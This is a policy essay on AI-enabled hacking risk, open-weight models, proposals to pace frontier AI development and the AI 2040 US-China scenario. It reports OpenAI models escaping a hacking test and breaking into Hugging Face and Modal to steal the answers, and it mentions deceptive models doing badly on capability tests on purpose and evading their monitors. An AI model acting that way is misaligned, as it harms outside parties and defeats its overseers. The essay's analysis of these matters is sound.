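Narayanan and Kapoor feared that such powers would grow. They asked supporters of extraordinary measures whether they would also restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release or limit the movement of researchers between countries, and they cited the Pentagon's designation as a sign of where this could lead. Within weeks, the Fable order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using their own company's model, a restriction close to limiting researchers' movement. But the government withdrew the order in under three weeks, so extraordinary powers do not always expand. The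 same person could impose and remove the restriction without the agreement of a court or legislature.

### Encryption and earlier bug-finding tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so a ban that looked prudent would have greatly harmed the public.

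The comparison with encryption is limited because a model that writes working attacks can damage other people's systems directly, while encryption mostly protects its user. Officials feared encryption because it also protected criminals. Restricting such a model for a while might therefore do more good, and less harm to ordinary users, than restricting encryption did.

Their other example is a closer parallel. For years, programmers have had free tools that look for software flaws on a scale no person could match. A "fuzzer", for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders paid for much of the development and had better access to the systems being tested. The tools became a standard part of defence without any extraordinary intervention.

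This shows that defenders can cope with a large improvement in finding flaws. But Mythos often works out whether a failure is exploitable and how, which a fuzzer usually leaves to a person. It also found a flaw that automated tools had missed millions of times. Teenagers did bring down major shopping sites and search engines during the earlier transition, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government intervention would plausibly have reduced the damage.

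For cybersecurity, they now propose using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and extending payments for experts who report flaws beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they would improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. They argue that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so society can intervene at each of these points.

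Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less optimistic about biology. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went as well as the American vaccine programme for COVID-19. He is describing defence after a virus has begun to spread, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's measures are meant to stop an attack earlier, so they could take effect sooner. But they would stop fewer attacks if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get. The balance may well favour defenders in software and attackers in biology, in which case a single policy for all capable models would be wrong for one of the two fields.

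### Whether hospitals can adapt in time

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In that time, defenders have to confirm that flaws are real, report them, write patches and get every user to install them. An attacker needs only one flaw that some victim has not yet patched.

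So far, repairs have lagged behind the discovery of flaws. By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. It was still early, since the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, but the company acknowledged that the low number of repairs partly reflected a shortage of people.

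*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had listed 26,153 findings in open-source software, of which 202 were fixed. This is less than 1%, but it understates what maintainers did, because Anthropic had reported only about 2,500 of the findings to them. By Garrity's count, they had fixed about 8% of those. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, or about 17% of the reported findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and could not reconcile the two counts.

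He also found that Claude overstated how severe the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The urgent backlog is therefore smaller than the headline suggests, but maintainers have to read the reports to find out which flaws matter.

Companies that repair their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws. Epic, the health-records company whose sepsis tool did badly in hospitals, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own software. It found some that could have let intruders see patient data undetected, and paused some product development to fix them, as reported by Hook (2026) in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*. The company announced this in September, five months after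 Glasswing began. Epic has nearly 44% of the American market for records in acute care, so its fixes protect a large share of hospitals, though a single flaw it missed would expose them all.

Suppliers can write a patch much faster than hospitals can install it everywhere. The computer scientist Rahul Gomes told Hook that a bank can shut down a system for an hour to update it, but a hospital cannot. In July BeyondTrust patched several serious flaws in its remote-access software, which hospitals use to manage medical devices and records. It updated its cloud customers automatically, but nearly 2,000 systems that customers ran themselves remained exposed online, according to Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of customers, not only hospitals.

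Some medical devices cannot be patched. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed a KU Leuven researcher about protecting them. As the title suggests, a hospital has to secure the device's surroundings instead, for example by separating an old scanner from the rest of its network. This work takes staff and money, and access to Mythos does little to speed it up.

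Hospitals are short of both. Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, blames regulatory failures, tight funding and consolidation in the industry. The sector was also late to organise. The health-care group CHAI set up a team to write defence playbooks only in August, four months after Mythos appeared, as Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

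Hospitals can respond quickly to an urgent software flaw. On 17 November a federal agency warned of a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, and by the next day hospitals were checking their networks and devices and installing patches. The American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospital operations, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). But one day is too short to show that no attacker got in, and hospitals had only one flaw to deal with in this case. If AI produced dozens of such warnings a month, the same technology departments would have to choose which ones to act on.

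A few months of restriction therefore seem to be enough for a large supplier with its own engineers and access to the model, but they are not enough for the hospitals with the oldest equipment and smallest budgets, unless somebody pays for the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments have not done this. They describe the federal record on resilience as underwhelming, even on measures that both camps support. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local institutions to act together, and it is much easier for a president to restrict a company. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that keep neglecting resilience may be left with only extraordinary measures, which would be more onerous and less effective.

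### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could obey the Fable order within hours because every user reached the model through servers that the company controlled. After an open release, copies of the weights sit on computers around the world, and the developer cannot disable them. Users can also run the model without classifiers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep no records that anyone else could inspect. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's open Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by March 2026.

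For people worried about misuse or a loss of control, the problem with open-weight models is that a release can't be reversed. If researchers discover afterward that a model can do something very dangerous, governments can only defend against it, because the model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A mistaken restriction on a closed model can end quickly, as Fable's did after 18 days.

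Supporters of open models see the same permanence as a strength. No foreign government can cut off a European hospital that runs a model on its own machines. The companies whose work stopped in June could have kept working if they had been using an open model. Defenders who are not on any company's partner list can also use an open model to check their own systems.

The strength of both arguments depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In April, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that, by Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so this estimate is a reasonable guide to the lag of open models. At that lag, open models would have matched Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, in early November.

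The gap in hacking ability could be wider or narrower than the average. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, cited reports that a Chinese open-weight model could already match leading American models at some tasks in finding flaws, according to a CNBC interview quoted on Slashdot. That would not mean the model can do everything Mythos can, but the record contains no evidence that restricting access will delay the spread of such capabilities by years.

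### The July letter and Anthropic's position

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, which surprised Silicon Valley and raised the prospect of new restrictions. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many military systems. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed the letter by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little late, OpenAI.

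The letter's signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because intruders can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. Like Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, they also warn about single points of failure. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run models, and cloud companies can host open models without paying a rival.

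The letter also defends distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. American officials and companies accuse Chinese laboratories of using it without permission to copy abilities from American models. If they are right, developers can copy part of a closed model's capability through ordinary use, and keeping its weights secret protects it less than it seems to.

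Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. On 27 July Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He wants governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

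The last of these could still amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic considers it fit for the public only with safeguards that run on the company's servers. An open model with the same abilities would have no such safeguards once someone downloaded it. A regulator that applied Anthropic's standard would probably have to fail it, unless the developer had found a way to remove the dangerous abilities from the weights. Amodei's position is consistent, since a test can also show that a model is harmless enough to publish, but fewer open models would pass as models become more capable.

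Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the complaint about distillation odd in an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also points out that a July incident involving Hugging Face arose from models that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability, and had nothing to do with open weights. The incident is a good reason not to assume that closed models are contained, but it doesn't show that open ones are safer, because OpenAI could at least stop its test.

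An American testing law would also be hard to enforce against a model that a Chinese company publishes in China. The government could ban American websites from hosting it and American companies from using it, but a criminal could still download it from a foreign website. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation are meant to address this by slowing foreign developers, which helps only as long as export controls and safeguards against copying work.

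### Chinese models in American companies

In April 2026 two House committees began investigating a narrower risk, that of American companies building Chinese models into their products (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Their Republican chairs, Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

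Their report, published on 20 November, found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

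These recommendations are much milder than a ban on open weights. They would protect the government and critical services from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, or from dependence on a supplier that might stop publishing. They would not stop an attacker who downloads the same model, so they don't address the danger that Thompson and Amodei worry about. They could also be awkward to enforce, because a contractor may not know that a product it buys contains a distant derivative of Qwen.

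Support for American open models fits Narayanan and Kapoor's program well, since it would add suppliers and give defenders better tools they can run themselves. It would also deliberately narrow the gap between open and closed models. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept the procurement rules and still object to narrowing that gap, because each improvement in the best open model shortens the delay that a restriction like Glasswing's can provide.

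## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, four days after technology companies defended open-weight models in an open letter, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow down automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

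The signatories reason that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They think society might need to slow development to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow them all down together.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and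 Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to a headline from The Information that The AI Daily Brief listed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The cautious wording attracted people who want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

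### The Hugging Face incident

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken out of an internal test of their hacking ability. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. The models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

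OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a law that takes effect only on release would not have covered it. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the letter came out. A company has an obvious incentive to decide that it hasn't reached that level, which helps explain why so many employees wanted someone else to be able to judge.

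The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model it is only testing. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because the models were pursuing a higher score, not designing their successors.

### Anthropic's evidence on automated research

Most of the public evidence that AI research is close to automation comes from Anthropic, which published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without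 AI. Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower, because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. They are more useful for comparing models.

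A more ambitious experiment gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

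Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choice only about 20% of the time. So Claude often improves on researchers' mistakes, but in April it was still far from replacing their good decisions.

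Claude did best on tasks that already had a numerical measure of success, such as the speed test and the supervision experiment. On such tasks, an agent can try something, check the score and try again. Choosing which problem to work on has no such score, and Anthropic says Claude is still well behind people at it. If that choice matters most, Claude remains a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress by itself.

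Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI research. Most progress, it argues, comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude now does well. If so, AI can speed research up a great deal without inventing anything like the transformer, the design behind current language models. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration, but full automation would also need someone or something to supply the occasional great idea.

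Better tests may not settle the question soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most useful in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR had already found that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could assess.

### Whether the gains would compound

For an intelligence explosion to happen, research has to be fast and each improvement has to make the next one easier to reach. Nathan Lambert, who researches open language models, argues that friction keeps the gains from compounding this way.

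Anthropic has met some of this friction. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have more ideas than they can pursue. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI did 80% of a company's research work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would be only five times as fast (1/0.2 = 5). Any further gain would require shrinking the human share. In June, Anthropic thought it was heading for large, compounding efficiency gains, with people still setting the direction.

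The supply of chips also limits how much AI can speed up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI assistance accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration at Anthropic, not the 80% that METR estimated. He assumes that the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the chips available for research. If AI doubled the effective amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. To make it twice as fast, the company would also have to double its research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to add compute when its researchers become more productive, so some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI comes from the extra chips.

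His formula partly supports both sides. A tenfold increase in labour with no new chips would speed up progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55), which is much less than an explosion but enormous by the standards of any other industry. The formula also implies that a government could slow the process by limiting research compute, even if it could do nothing about the AI researchers themselves.

Some new algorithms help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones, so research limited to a fixed stock of chips would gain less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this friction weakens the case for an intelligence explosion but expects the effect to be small. Like several others in this debate, he asks AI companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

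The evidence therefore supports the letter's premise as the employees carefully worded it. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much that would speed up progress. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming can accept both statements.

### The problem with limits on loss

To slow AI down on purpose, governments or companies would need to agree on what to slow. In November Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company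 cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which companies normally keep secret. But he thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. His best examples are OpenAI's models. The table gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, reported in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

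| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies could also easily evade such a limit by changing their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as good. If they obeyed it, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.89 at OpenAI can't be compared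 with a loss of 0.89 at Anthropic.

### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is easier to define than capability, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold used in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. Kaplan adds in the post that many of them used considerably less. The figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification cited in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*.

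The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold may still cover Anthropic's best models. But a rule for monitoring frontier models should not depend on which of a company's leading models happened to need a large training run.

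According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that the company had regarded the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold as a starting point when it backed California's law, and that since June it had proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. He also said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That last claim is hard to check, since McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use.

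A threshold of 10²⁵ would be an improvement, though perhaps a short-lived one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, better methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. The disclosure also poses a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller clusters may already be enough to train a dangerous model.

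Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable the model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Narayanan, from the other side of the debate, had already argued that fully automated self-improvement is a better target for regulation than compute.

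These measures are harder to enforce. An inspector can count chips, but a company could prepare a model to do badly on a capability test, and a sufficiently deceptive model might do so on its own. The most important figure, the acceleration of research, is also very uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9, and a legal limit of 2 would fall in the middle of it.

Public benchmarks could give a cruder warning. In simulations, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* detected a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months. By then, a company would have made four to six months of progress at the ordinary rate. The method also needs scores from the best models, so it would work badly if companies stopped releasing them.

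### Counting the compute that goes into research

Another approach is to limit how companies use their chips. The letter left the design of such tools to others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter in August with 23 recommendations. In November, two members of the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a plan based on research compute. It proposes that each company regularly report how it divides its compute and have an independent auditor verify the report. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. A cap would reduce the 64% to 15%, and the company could put the freed compute toward customers or safety work.

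Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. By Tadepalli's formula, the cut in their example would roughly halve the pace of software progress, since (15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put something more durable in place.

Unlike limits on training runs, this plan doesn't depend on whether a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, because the cap covers all the experiments that lead up to it. The company can also keep selling its existing models, and might even serve more customers, so the plan is easier to reconcile with rapid diffusion than a ban on new models.

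Pacing only capabilities research requires distinguishing it from safety research. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, could count as safety or as product development, and it makes the model more useful either way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting a dangerous one. They would largely ignore work that needs little compute. They concede that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simplest, but the company could not then use the freed compute for safety.

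Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic published its own figures for all three and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. One company's voluntary figures cannot support a limit on the whole industry, but they show that a company can produce and publish them.

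### Self-interest and enforcement

Critics answered the letter within days. According to The AI Daily Brief, their main charges were that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition, were advertising their own virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the employees asked only for preparation. That answers people who object to a slowdown now, but does little to answer those who distrust the companies' motives. The reply to that distrust is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Anthropic wrote in June that a single company could pause immediately, but that pausing alone would achieve much less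 because it would mostly change who was in front. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down at least a little on its own. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the top companies are within two months of one another, a six-week delay would use up most of the leader's advantage. But a delay in pretraining doesn't by itself stop reinforcement learning on existing models, and Kaplan's own figures show how much progress reinforcement learning can bring.

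The evidence on self-interest is mixed too. McCandlish expects a 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. A company seeking only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose such a rule. But the bill Anthropic was circulating in October would have let evaluators certify themselves. Amodei is responsible for the company's lobbying, unlike the employees who signed the letter.

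The more serious objection is that a pause would be hard to enforce, and Anthropic concedes much of this. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its equipment has many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments have verified compliance with arms treaties, but developing the equipment and trust to do so took decades. The employees can fairly reply that this is why they asked for new tools. Their request still assumes the tools are possible, and nobody has yet shown they would work against a government determined to cheat.

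Financial pressure could weaken any agreement long before secret training did. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, so a government that ordered a slowdown would risk many voters' savings. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China, whose cooperation the plan needs, has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

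### From the option of a slowdown to a slowdown

Within two months, some of the letter's signatories were asking for more than preparation. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

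Governments have moved more cautiously. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the administration later issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to accept measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Both steps could help the authorities find out what is happening inside a company, but neither limits how fast a company can develop AI. The FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop a dangerous model, was still in committee in September.

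In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that goes further. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under one of his proposals, a company that had trained a frontier-advancing model would have to wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. During the wait, evaluators could examine the new model and the company could keep working with its previous one. The rule would therefore slow research without stopping it, and its effect would depend almost entirely on the number of days.

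Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. He would instead pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

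## The US-China agreement proposed in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of the negotiation Lifland wants, in which the United States and China agree to limit AI together. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the scenario to Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. They present it as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

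Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI 2040 assumes American leaders make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The agreement therefore has to work even if each side expects the other to break it. Corrections to details continued after the July release.

### From a halt in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

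In the scenario, several shocks, such as the release of Mythos, convince the US government that it is losing control of AI. Analysts warn that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint rules. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, and by 2030 the two countries are ready to restart it under supervision.

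The few companies that design or make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries close to them. The US and Chinese governments begin by ordering these companies to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories to check.

The US and Chinese governments also have to find existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. The governments can trace many of the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

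The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes inference data centres, which only run approved models for customers, and R&D data centres, which are much more dangerous because they can train new models. Technology companies still own and operate both kinds, but devices and auditors from the two governments record what happens in the R&D centres. Almost all research, including code and algorithms, becomes public, but the model weights stay inside the data centres.

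To protect the weights, the supplement limits the data leaving an R&D centre to about one megabyte a second. Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades, which seems too optimistic for models of today's size. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, could be sent in under 12 days (10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds). The weights would have to fill about 630 terabytes for the theft to take 20 years. The limit is still useful, because researchers and the public compete for the same connection and a public database keeps a copy of everything sent, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research.

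From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the models. AI 2040 proposes getting most of the improvement from additional chips, which inspectors can count, and as little as possible from better algorithms, which a secret project could copy.

In the mid-2030s the limit on AI capabilities stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. AI 2040 doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy. It relies on keeping them in sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says this would not work on a superintelligence, which is why the halt comes before AI reaches that level. Up to billions of these AIs then spend years working on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident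 in the results, they give aligned AIs the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The agreement has no court or police force to enforce it, so it relies on each country being able to destroy the other's AI chips. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build data centres where the other could easily attack them, including American ones in Mongolia. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Mongolia has little electricity, an AI 2040 author replied that AI will need new power plants anyway and that some could be built there.

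### Why the authors also fear going too slowly

*AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence for a decade or two rather than as long as possible, mainly on the grounds that the agreement will probably fail eventually. Alexander points to nuclear arms control. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

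*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the agreement will collapse or become much weaker before 2040 at about 50%. If the annual risk were constant from 2030, it would be about 6.7%, and an agreement meant to last 25 years would have about an 18% chance of surviving (0.5^2.5). A collapse would restart the race, possibly with more chips and better algorithms than before. The authors therefore want the world to gain something from the delay, such as a working alignment method.

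Hidden chips are another reason to hurry, since a secret project using them would get closer to dangerous AI every year. Technical progress is also a reason, because it could one day let someone train a dangerous model on a university's computers. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent. He thinks these risks would allow a somewhat longer delay than the other reasons, but still decades at most.

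### How inspectors could check a data centre

Inspectors would have to verify that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips. Researchers have described six largely independent layers of checks for this. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it one time in 64. But that assumes the failures are unrelated, and a government that could threaten its engineers might defeat several layers at once.

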